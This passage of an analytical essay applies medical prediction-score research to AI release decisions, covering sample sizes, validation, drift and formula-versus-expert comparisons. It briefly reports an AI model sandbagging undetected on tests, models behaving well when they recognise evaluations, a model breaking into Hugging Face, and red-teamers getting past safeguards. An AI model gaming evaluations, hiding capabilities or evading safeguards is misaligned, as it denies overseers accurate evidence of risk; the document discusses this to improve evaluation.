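where R² measures how well the inputs predict the outcome. With 20 inputs and an R² of 0.1, the answer is 1,698 cases. Weak inputs need more cases because chance patterns are harder to tell from real ones.

The table shows how much the requirement varies. The first two rows come from Riley and colleagues, and the third from *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*. The last two apply the same method to an invented five-input score for an outcome that occurs in 10% of cases.

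| Score | Candidate inputs | Cases needed | Events needed | Events per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia in pregnancy | 30 | 5,249 | 263 | 8.75 |
| Return of a blood clot | 30 | 5,143 | 692 | 23.1 |
| Example with strong inputs | 19 | 488 | 91 | 4.79 |
| Invented: inputs explain 15% of the variation | 5 | about 600 | 60 | 12 |
| Invented: inputs explain half of the variation | 5 | about 180 | 18 | 3.6 |

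These are minimums, meant to give a good result only on average. In one example in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025), 300 patients were enough for acceptable average calibration, but a patient with a 27% risk could receive quite different predictions depending on which 300 people were studied. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, suggest a stricter standard, such as a sample size at which 80% of the scores built would reach the target. They also report that most published clinical models still come from samples that are too small.

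### Why AI models supply too few cases

Even 18 events would mean 18 models that had each led to severe harm. No such record exists, and nobody would want to wait for one. Machine learning is more complex than ordinary regression, and Riley and colleagues warn that it may need over ten times as many events per input.

The number of models also overstates the evidence. Suppose twelve companies have each released four major models, 48 in total. Models from the same company share training methods, data and safety staff, so if one has a hidden flaw, the others may have it too. If the correlation between outcomes within a company is 0.5, the 48 models carry about as much information as 19 independent ones (48 / (1 + 3 × 0.5)). Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are an extreme case because they share an underlying model. Companies also learn from the same public research and train on much of the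 same public text, which reduces the figure further.

The developer's own decisions also distort the record. Most patients in the Ottawa study had an X-ray whether or not the doctor suspected a fracture, so the researchers could see the outcome in both groups. But a developer never learns what a withheld model would have done. If it releases a worrying model with strong safeguards and no harm follows, the record shows warning signs without a bad outcome. A formula fitted to many such cases would score the warning signs as harmless.

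### Substitutes for severe harm

A developer could fit its score to an outcome more common than severe harm. For misuse, the closest substitute is probably a human uplift trial. Researchers randomly give some participants the model and others only the usual tools, such as internet search, then compare how well the two groups do a task that resembles part of an attack. Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the model. But the task has to be a safe stand-in, volunteers may have less skill or patience than real attackers, and the trial does not show how many people would attempt an attack. Because each case in a release score is a model, a trial with 200 participants still provides only one outcome. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers often investigate uplift too little, even for cyberattacks, and that realistic tests are slow and expensive.

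Incidents are real events, but Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, so they may over-represent events that attract public attention. A popular model will also collect more reports than an equally dangerous one with few users. Some harm appears only after another company has built the model into a product, when it may be hard to trace to the model.

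Near misses, such as an attack that someone stopped in time, happen more often than disasters, but a company finds more of them if it looks harder. OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, and a less visible break-in might have gone unrecorded. A score fitted to near misses could therefore make the most watchful company's models look the most dangerous.

Successful red-team attacks, in which testers get past a model's safeguards, are easier to collect in large numbers. They measure the strength of the safeguards and the skill of the testers, but not the damage that would follow. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, but according to Anthropic, weaker models could have produced the same results. The choice of testers also matters. Ziosi and colleagues describe supposedly external assessments in which the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined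 the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results.

A company could also ask a panel to judge each decision to release or withhold a model a year later, which would give it a verdict on every model. But the panel would know what had happened since, and might call a reckless release sensible because nothing went wrong. Showing the panel only what the company knew at the time would remove the hindsight, but the verdict would then be another expert judgment based on the same evidence.

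None of these substitutes is good enough to be the only outcome. They have different faults, so the case for including an input in the score is stronger if it predicts both uplift and near misses than if it predicts only one.

### Equal weights

When there is no outcome data, the simplest method is to choose sensible inputs, put them on a common scale and add them up. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) gives an example from the University of Oregon, which wanted to predict how staff would later rate its psychology graduate students. An equal-weight sum of test scores, previous grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the later ratings. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students.

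Dawes compared the methods in five studies. The table gives the correlation between each method's predictions and the true values.

| What people predicted | Human judges, on average | Formulas fitted to the judges | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
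| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Oregon staff ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of shapes in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | not reported |

Equal weights did better than the average judge in every study. They also did better than weights fitted to outcomes in every study except the first, which had 861 patients for 11 inputs. The Illinois studies had 90 students for 10 inputs. According to Dawes, fitted weights are too unstable to be worth using with fewer than 15 to 20 cases per input.

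His explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, doctors recorded features of each tissue sample and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

The method requires relevant inputs, and a higher value on each must point in the same direction whatever the values of the others. The designer also has to standardise the inputs, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the score. Anthropic's jailbreak scale partly does this by scoring every axis in points, although equal points on different axes need not mean equal danger.

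Adding can work even when the true relationship involves multiplication. In the laboratory task, the experimenters calculated each shape's value by multiplying pairs of features, and a plain sum still reached 0.97. But that figure is an average over the whole range of cases, and a release score matters most for rare, extreme ones.

A bigger obstacle to using these results for release decisions is that an equal-weight score can rank a model against earlier ones but gives no probability to compare with a risk threshold. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the best of several options, such as the strongest applicants, but a developer has to decide whether one model is safe enough.

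Equal weights can still help people who disagree about priorities. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new bullet, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers asked policymakers what mattered to them and identified three concerns, which were stopping an attacker, avoiding serious injury and protecting bystanders. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the three equally and had ballistics experts rate each bullet. The city council accepted the result. A regulator could similarly choose the inputs to a release score and leave the ratings to technical staff. However, Denver happened to have a bullet available that was both more effective and less harmful than the one in use, and a developer choosing between releasing and withholding a model will rarely have an option that is better in every respect.

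### Formulas fitted to experts

The other method uses experts' past judgments in place of outcomes. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) tested it on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had read 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. Goldberg fitted a formula to each psychologist's ratings, using the questionnaire's 11 scores as inputs. He used the real diagnoses only afterwards, to see whether the psychologist or the formula was more accurate.

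The formula was more accurate than the psychologist it modeled in 86% of cases. The gain was small, from an average correlation of 0.28 to 0.31, but it also held for patients Goldberg had left out when fitting the formulas. Even when he fitted them to only 86 patients, the formulas did better 72% of the time.

People are inconsistent. A tired or distracted psychologist may rate the same patient differently on two days, while a formula always gives the same answer. On the other hand, a simple weighted sum loses any skill that lies in spotting unusual combinations. Goldberg showed that the formula is more accurate than the expert when

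G × E × (1 − J) > C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − J²)

E is how well a weighted sum of the inputs can predict the outcome, and J is how well another can predict the expert's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums. C, which measures the expert's extra skill, is the correlation between the part of the outcome and the part of the ratings that the sums don't explain. For the average psychologist, the left side was about 0.07 and the right side about 0.05, so the formula removed slightly more error than it lost in skill.

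The scaling of the inputs also affects how well a formula predicts. In a study of 43 bank loan officers who tried to predict which firms would go bankrupt, most did better than the formulas derived from their own judgments. Goldberg later reanalysed the data after rescaling some very skewed financial ratios, and 72% of the formulas then did better than the officers.

A formula fitted to experts' judgments keeps the errors they share. If every member of a safety team trusts a benchmark that has leaked into the training data, the formula will give weight to that benchmark in every case. Dawes also found that formulas with random weights of the correct sign did about as well on average as formulas fitted to the judges. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the right inputs consistently, and little from matching how much weight the experts gave each one.

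Goldberg's results suggest that developers could instead average their experts' ratings. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings had a correlation of 0.35, better than the typical formula, while a formula fitted to that average had a correlation of 0.33. Goldberg regarded pooling as inefficient because every expert has to judge every case, but this is manageable for a developer with a few major releases a year. The argument for a formula would then depend less on accuracy than on its being fixed before anyone knows which model it will hold back.

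A developer that wanted a formula anyway would have too few past releases to fit one. It could instead write 100 fictional but realistic test reports and ask each expert to rate them independently. Unlike the panels that estimated the probability of cyberattacks, these experts would only need to say how worrying each report was.

### An invented release score

Suppose a developer builds a score from the five inputs below. The example is invented, and higher values always mean more danger.

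| Input | What the developer would measure | Would two teams get the same result? |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability | Share of 50 fixed tasks the model completes | Nearly, if they use the same prompts, tools and computing budget |
| Help to novices | Difference in success rate between people with and without the model | Only roughly, unless the trials are large |
| Weak safeguards | Share of red-team attacks that succeed in 40 hours | Only if the testers are equally skilled |
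| Hidden sabotage | Share of planted sabotage attempts that monitors miss | Nearly, if they use the same tasks and monitors |
| Added danger | Experts' rating, from 0 to 4, of how far the model exceeds what attackers already have | Probably not |

Even the first input needs strict instructions, since Ziosi and colleagues report that small differences in prompting can change test results considerably. The second input is subject to chance. If 30% of 50 people with the model succeed and 20% of 50 people without it do, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points either way.

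To put the inputs on one scale, the developer takes each input, subtracts its average for ten earlier models and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much those models varied. Suppose the new model is 2 standard deviations above average for hacking, 0.5 above for help to novices, 1 below for weak safeguards and 1 above for hidden sabotage. The earlier models' average rating for added danger was 2, with a standard deviation of 0.8. One team rates the new model 2, which is average, so the total score is (2 + 0.5 − 1 + 1 + 0) / 5, or 0.5. Another team rates it 4, which is 2.5 standard deviations above average, so the total score is 1.0. With a cut-off of 0.75, the two teams would reach opposite decisions because they rated one input differently.

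Another flaw in the sum is that strong safeguards against misuse lower the total but do nothing to stop the model from sabotaging its developer's work. Misuse and sabotage are separate routes to harm, so they need separate scores. The developer could also make the fifth input more reliable by running the 50 hacking tasks on the strongest models already available and recording how many of them only the new model completes.

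## Validating a score on new models

A developer will probably test its release score first on models it already knows. The score is likely to look good, because the developer chose the inputs and cut-off with those models in mind. Medical scores often lose accuracy when researchers validate them on new cases.

### Old cases and new ones

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the problem in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, using the records of 20,207 injured patients, 3,089 of whom died within 28 days. They predicted death from four real predictors, such as age and blood pressure, and ten inputs unrelated to the outcome. A score built on all the patients had a c-index of 0.815. They then built new scores on smaller samples and tested each one on the sample used to build it. With small samples, the c-index ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The highest values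 came mostly from chance patterns in the unrelated inputs.

Researchers can correct for some of this without new patients. In bootstrapping, they draw a random sample from the original patients, in which some appear more than once, and repeat every step of building the score on it. The resulting score usually does better on its own sample than on the original data. The average gap over many repeats estimates how much the first result overstated the score's performance. Collins and colleagues advise against the more familiar method of randomly setting some patients aside for testing. It leaves less data for both building and testing the score, and researchers may be tempted to repeat the split until they like the result.

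Bootstrapping only estimates accuracy for patients like the original ones. External validation uses different patients, and each kind has a rough equivalent for AI.

| Validation in medicine | Equivalent for a release score |
|---|---|
| Later patients at the same hospital | The same developer's next models |
| Patients at other hospitals | Other developers' models |
| A different population, such as children instead of adults | A different kind of model, such as one that anyone can download |
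| Build on all hospitals but one, test on that one, and repeat for each | Build on all developers but one, test on that one, and repeat for each |

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a review that tested 104 scores for cardiovascular disease on new patients. The median c-index, which measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About a third of the fall seems to have occurred because the new patients had more similar risks, which made them harder to rank. Similarly, a release score might easily distinguish a 2023 model from a 2026 one but be unable to rank this year's releases.

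Most medical scores are never tested this way. *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models* (Arshi, Cowley and colleagues, 2025) followed a random sample of 109 articles that introduced new scores between 1995 and 2020. Researchers later validated a score from only 18 of these articles (17%) on outside data, and in eight of those cases, only people who had not helped build the score did the validation.

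Hospitals used some of the scores without external validation. Arshi and colleagues surveyed the scores' developers and received replies about 34 of the articles. Doctors had used the scores from 17 of these articles in patient care, but only four of the 17 had been externally validated. The response rate was low, so these figures are rough. Researchers were about four times as likely to validate a score if the original article presented it in usable form, such as a complete formula, although this estimate is imprecise. An AI developer that kept its release score secret would make outside validation much harder.

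### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often miss it while it is developing. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of US hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model, which was meant to warn doctors. The model repeatedly scores each patient from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported a c-index of 0.76 to 0.83.

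Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found a c-index of 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the score missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total. Only 843 of these alerts were for patients with sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Only 183 of those 843 patients had not received antibiotics on time, the group for whom a warning is most useful.

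Much of the gap came from how Epic defined the outcome. In the University of Michigan IHPI article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The score was therefore trained to predict whether and when doctors would recognise sepsis. Singh considered this a less useful thing to predict, though he did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

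In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this mattered. They calculated the score's accuracy three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of the later predictions.

| Predictions counted | C-index | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
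| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before doctors ordered tests or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the score did no better than chance. About 5% of all the stays involved sepsis, and an alert did not help doctors tell which ones. Earlier predictions also used less information, which would make any score somewhat less accurate. But the Epic score used antibiotics as an input, so part of its apparent accuracy came from doctors already suspecting sepsis. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage.

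A release score could easily have the same fault. Suppose a developer included the hours its staff had spent on red-team attacks. Staff probably spend longer on models that already worry them, so the score would agree well with the safety team's final verdict without adding anything to it. The developer can avoid this by using only inputs that it fixes before anyone forms an opinion of the model, such as the result of a standard test given to every model for the same number of hours.

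Epic released a second version of its sepsis score in 2022. It uses a different statistical method and lets each hospital system adjust the score to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The study compared the systems using, for each one, the cut-off that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

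| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-index | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version, redesigned after outside criticism, was clearly better. Its c-index was close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version in the same study. The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised sepsis.

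The cut-offs give more reason to doubt that one limit would work for every developer. A score of 20 would have raised an alert in Michigan but not in the other three systems. Similarly, if two AI companies test their models with different tools and computing budgets, a hacking score of 60% may mean something different at each company, and a regulator that set a common limit would unintentionally treat them unequally.

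The bottom row of the table shows that a score may not be useful for some cases. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, so they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. They also tested the new version while it was already sending alerts. This could have made the score look more accurate, because an alert might prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and cultures, which were part of the study's definition of sepsis. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which makes a large distortion less likely.

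### The Ottawa ankle rule at other hospitals

The Ottawa ankle rule had a much better record. In *Diagnostic accuracy of the Ottawa Ankle and Midfoot Rules*, Beckenkamp, Lin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 66 studies of the ankle rule and the related midfoot rule, and found a pooled sensitivity of 99.4% for the ankle rule. It did not seem to matter whether a doctor or another health professional examined the patient. Bachmann and colleagues had earlier calculated that, if 15% of patients have a fracture, a patient with a negative result has less than a 1.4% chance of having one.

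Gomes and colleagues, whose own review was less favourable, note that pooled sensitivity was somewhat lower, at 96.4%, in studies with a low risk of bias. Specificity ranged from 2% to 69% across the studies they pooled. A hospital that adopts the rule can be fairly confident that it will miss few fractures, but can't know in advance how many X-rays it will save.

Several features of the ankle rule may explain why it worked better in new settings than the first sepsis score. Its inputs are physical signs that don't depend on a hospital's billing or prescribing habits. An X-ray establishes the outcome independently of the rule, and anyone can read the criteria and test them. A release score could copy some of this by using a few published inputs with exact instructions, but it would still lack an independent way to establish the outcome.

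### How scores go stale

Even a score that has passed many tests can become inaccurate. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe how it performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001, it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, but only 2.8% died. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Fewer patients died, probably because surgery and aftercare had improved.

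EuroSCORE's c-index showed no steady decline in those ten years, so it still ranked patients about as well as before, but its average prediction rose from 1.4 to 2.7 times the true rate. This kind of drift would be especially damaging to a risk threshold, and checking only whether riskier cases still score higher would not reveal it.

Changes in measurement can also make a score less accurate. Van Calster and colleagues cite a machine learning model that detected hip fractures from X-ray images with a c-index of 0.78. The c-index fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fracture patients with others who were similar in age, pain and other traits, and to 0.52 when they also matched scanner make and the urgency of the order. Most of the model's apparent performance came from the circumstances of the scan, which can change when a hospital buys new equipment.

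Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no prediction model is validated once and for all. They recommend that hospitals test a score locally before adopting it, then keep monitoring and updating it.

### Faster drift in frontier AI

EuroSCORE became badly inaccurate over a decade. A release score could become badly inaccurate between one model and the next, because the models, the tests and the world around them all change quickly.

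Benchmarks saturate, which means that the best models reach the top of the scale. The hacking input to the invented release score, for example, counts how many of 50 tasks a model completes and compares that number with the results of ten earlier models. Suppose those ten completed 20 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 8. A model that completes 36 is then 2 standard deviations above average, and one that completes all 50 is 3.75 above. No later model can score higher than 3.75, even if it is more capable. OpenAI had this problem in 2026, when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench.

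Updating the comparison group creates a different error. If the latest ten models complete 40 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 5, the score of the model that completes 36 drops from 2 to −0.8. The model is as capable as before, but its score now implies that it is safer than average. The developer should therefore keep the comparison group fixed and add harder tasks to the test.

Test items also leak into training data. If a model can solve 40% of unfamiliar tasks and has memorised the answers to 30% of the test, it will score 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). On a hacking test, the leak makes the model look more dangerous than it is. On a test of whether it refuses harmful requests, a leak may make it look safer than it is, because it has learned to refuse those particular requests. A total that combines both kinds of test could be too high or too low. OpenAI tried to reduce this problem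 in its second test of Astra, which used 20 newer flaws.

A released model can also become more capable without being changed. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier system can do depends on the prompts, the tools connected to it and the other systems it works with. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. A model that completes each of ten steps 90% of the time will finish the whole task 35% of the time, if the steps are independent. If new software helps it catch its mistakes and raises the rate for each step to 97%, it will finish 74% of the time. A score from release day would not include that improvement, so the developer needs to repeat the tests when better tools appear.

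The baseline also changes over time. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that a cyber capability that is advanced today may later become common in defenders' work. It quotes an Amazon threshold that counts only the help a model gives beyond publicly available research and tools. One of Meta's thresholds concerns a model that can find and exploit critical flaws before defenders can find and patch them. Under either definition, a model could be above the threshold in January and below it in June because other people's tools had improved. The Fable 5 dispute centered on a similar comparison.

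AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Testers will see misbehaviour in 2% of tests. If the next model is no better but recognises 95% of tests, the figure will fall to 0.5%, and the developer may report a fourfold improvement. Since Astra underperformed on tests without being caught, a low measured rate needs support from other evidence, such as monitoring the model in real use.

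### What a clean record can prove

Someone might argue that elaborate validation is unnecessary because developers have released many models without a catastrophe. A short calculation gives the most that such a record can support. Assume that every release has the same probability p of leading to a catastrophe and that releases are independent of one another. The chance that n releases all pass without one is

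(1 − p)^n

Statisticians then ask how large p could be before so clean a record became surprising, usually meaning that it would happen less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives, for large n, approximately

p = 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

| Releases without a catastrophe | Upper bound on the rate per release |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
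| 60 | about 5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

Sixty releases without a catastrophe therefore support only the claim that the rate is below 5% per release. At 5%, the next 60 releases would lead to three catastrophes on average. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such releases, or 50 years at 60 a year. There may be good reasons to think the true rate is far below 5%, but they have to come from evidence other than the release record.

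Even the 5% bound is too low, because outcomes for models from the same company are not independent. If the 60 releases came from twelve companies with five models each, and outcomes within a company had a correlation of 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 20 independent releases, and the bound would rise to about 15%.

The assumption of a constant rate is weaker still. Most of the 60 models would be less capable than the next one, so their record of causing no harm is poor evidence about it. The formula also counts a model that has been available for only a month as a full success, although attackers may need a year to learn how to cause harm with it.

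A record with no catastrophes cannot validate a risk score, because nobody can calculate the score's sensitivity without any catastrophes to detect. Every model it flagged would look like a false alarm, whether the score was worthless or had prompted safeguards that prevented harm. Van Calster and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that an external validation needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If one release in 1,000 led to catastrophe, collecting 100 cases would take about 100,000 releases.

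### Tests that developers can run now

Developers can still check some parts of a score without waiting for a catastrophe. Hidden, recent test tasks address saturation and leakage. Staff or an outside body would write the tasks after the model's training data cutoff, keep them off the internet and retire them after use. They would also run one or two older models on every new set. If an older model completed 40% of the previous set but completes only 25% of the new one, the new set is harder, and the developer can adjust for that before comparing models. Each set has to be reasonably large, because at a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points either way with 20 tasks and about 10 with 100.

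A second team can rate the same model without seeing the first team's results. The two teams may disagree substantially, as experts in medicine sometimes do. Van Calster and colleagues report a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays. All seven agreed on only 52, and the median kappa between pairs was 0.59. The Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, includes a judgment about whether another diagnosis is less likely. The kappa for that item was 0.50.

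When two teams rate the same AI model, each should run the tests as well as make the judgments, since they may set up the model differently. The most useful result is how often their scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. If that happens for three models in ten, the score isn't yet a fixed procedure in practice, and the developer should rewrite the instructions for whichever input caused the disagreement.

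A developer can also score past models blind. It would fix the formula first, then give raters only the test results that existed on each model's release date, with names and dates removed. It would then compare the scores with what people later learned, such as how quickly outsiders broke the safeguards or whether the company had to restrict the model. Some raters will recognise a famous model from its results, so the developer should ask them to guess which model they are rating and report the findings with and without the ratings where they guessed correctly. It should also build the score on older models and test it on the newest ones, because a release decision always concerns a model newer than those used to build the score.

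The fourth check is to predict intermediate events, which happen often enough to tally. Before each release, the developer would publish the probability that, for example, an outside tester gets past the main safeguards within 30 days, or that a freely available model matches the new one's hacking score within six months. If it makes ten such predictions for each of six releases in a year and gives each event a 20% probability, about 12 of the 60 events should happen. If 24 do, the developer learns within a year or so that it has been underestimating these risks by half.

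Predictions about the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so 60 of them provide less evidence than 60 independent predictions would. At 12 events a year, one developer would also need more than eight years to reach the rule of thumb of 100 events. Nine developers that used the same definitions and pooled their results could get there in about one year. Poor predictions of broken safeguards would be a strong reason to distrust the same people's estimates of anything rarer, although good predictions would not prove that they can predict a catastrophe.

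## Comparing a score with expert judgment

A score that passes these tests could still be no better than the people who make release decisions now. Researchers have compared formulas with experts for about 70 years, and their results seem to conflict. Psychologists have mostly found that formulas predict at least as well as experts, while medical researchers have found that clinical decision rules rarely do better than doctors.

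### Formulas and experts since 1954

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies in which an expert and a formula had predicted the same outcome, such as whether a prisoner would break parole. He counted between 16 and 20, and in all but one the formula was about as accurate as the expert or more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the expert in 8, and the two were close to a tie in the other 64. Grove and Meehl suspected that the eight results favoring experts came partly from chance and partly from the experts having more information than the formula.

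The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Their advantage held regardless of the experts' experience, and it was larger when the experts had information from an interview. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) examined 67 studies of mental health practitioners and also found a modest advantage for formulas, 13% in the most rigorous studies.

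Almost half of the 136 studies found the formula and the experts about equally accurate. Equal accuracy favours the formula when experts are expensive and there are many decisions to make, as in parole or university admissions. This advantage matters less for a developer with only a few major releases a year.

### Clinical decision rules and doctors

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies in which doctors and a rule assessed the same patients. The studies spanned 13 conditions and included 46 comparisons, which the table sorts by how the rule did relative to the doctors.

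| | Rule gave fewer false alarms | About the same | Rule gave more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule missed fewer cases | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| About the same | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| Rule missed more cases | 2 | 5 | 1 |

No rule did better than the doctors on both measures, and one did worse on both. The next table gives the results for conditions that more than one study covered.

| Condition | Rule | Comparisons | Missed cases | False alarms |
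|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood clot in the lung | Wells | 9 | Similar in 8, more in 1 | Fewer in 1, similar in 6, more in 2 |
| Blood clot in a deep vein | Wells (a separate score) | 6 | Similar in 4, more in 2 | Fewer in 3, similar in 3 |
| Streptococcal sore throat | Centor or Walsh | 3 | Similar in 3 | Similar in 3 |
| Ankle or foot fracture | Ottawa | 3 | Similar in 3 | Fewer in 1, more in 2 |
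| Appendicitis | Alvarado or Fenyo | 2 | Similar in 1, more in 1 | Similar in 2 |

"Similar" means only that the researchers found no statistically significant difference. In one study of 80 children, doctors missed 6 of 17 fractures and the Ottawa rules missed none, but the study was too small for the difference to be significant, so the result counts as similar. Sanders and colleagues also judged that 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Some of the bias favoured the rules, because researchers may have known a patient's diagnosis when they calculated the score. Other bias favoured the doctors, who could say that an ankle needed no X-ray while knowing that the study would X-ray it anyway.

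Most studies of medical decision aids don't compare the aid with doctors' own judgment. JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017) summarizes a review by David Schriger and two colleagues of 2,060 articles published in *Annals of Emergency Medicine* from 1998 to 2015. Of these, 171 tested an aid to doctors' decisions. Only 48 of the aids were formal instruments, and the others included single blood tests and scans. Even after searching other journals, the reviewers found just 21 publications that compared an aid with doctors' judgment.

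In 21 comparisons of clinical decision aids with doctors' judgment, the aid did better in two and doctors clearly did better in six, according to ACEP Now (2018). The other 13 showed no clear difference. One of the two successful aids was a neural network for patients with chest pain, which ACEP Now describes as too unwieldy for general use. The other was the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which identifies injured patients who need a neck scan. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, suspects that the aids' true record is worse, because people who promote a rule have little reason to publish a comparison in which it did worse.

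### Equal ranking, different cut-offs

Sanders and colleagues think most differences between rules and doctors come from their cut-offs. For example, a doctor and a rule might sort 1,000 patients into the same four risk groups and differ only in whether to order a test for the third group.

| Risk group | With the disease | Without it | Rule | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50 | 50 | Test | Test |
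| Second | 30 | 150 | Test | Test |
| Third | 15 | 300 | Test | No test |
| Lowest | 5 | 400 | No test | No test |

The rule misses 5 cases and gives 500 false alarms, while the doctor misses 20 and gives 200. Both have a c-index of 0.85 because they rank the patients identically. The doctor gives 300 fewer false alarms but misses 15 more cases, so the rule's cut-off is better if a missed case is more than 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

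Sanders and colleagues include a study that compared doctors' judgment with the Wells score in 413 patients with a suspected clot in the lung. The doctors' results fell between the score's results at the two cut-offs tested.

| | Clots missed | False alarms among patients without a clot |
|---|---|---|
| Wells score, cut-off of 2 | 5% | 81% |
| Doctors | 14% | 62% |
| Wells score, cut-off of 4 | 17% | 59% |

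The score might look safer than the doctors from the top two rows alone, but slightly more dangerous from the bottom two alone.

The C-Spine Rule's success also depended partly on cut-offs. Morgenstern reports that the rule caught every injury and correctly cleared 44% of the other patients, while doctors caught 92% of injuries and correctly cleared 54% of the others. The researchers counted a patient as low-risk if the doctor put the chance of injury below 5%. Doctors would have caught more injuries with a 1% cut-off. But the rule was also somewhat better at ranking patients by risk, so the cut-off does not explain the whole difference.

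If a safety panel approves a model that would be rejected based on its risk score, the panel may see the same danger but accept more of it. More expertise would not settle that disagreement, which is about how much risk the public should bear. Scoring has the advantage that outsiders can see the cut-off, whereas a panel's cut-off is unstated and could move as a launch date approaches without any member noticing.

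### Other reasons for the conflict

In 33 of the 46 medical comparisons, the doctors collected their findings in a structured way, often including the findings that the rule used. These studies therefore compared a formula with structured rather than unstructured judgment. Sanders and colleagues cite evidence that structured data collection improves diagnosis by itself, which would have narrowed the gap between the doctors and the rules.

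Some rules also include the doctor's opinion. One input to the Wells score for lung clots is the doctor's judgment of whether another diagnosis is less likely than a clot. A study of 607 emergency patients compared that judgment alone with the full score. The judgment alone missed 46% of clots and gave false alarms for 24% of patients without one. The full score, at a cut-off of 4, missed 41% and gave false alarms for 22%, so the other inputs added little to the doctor's judgment.

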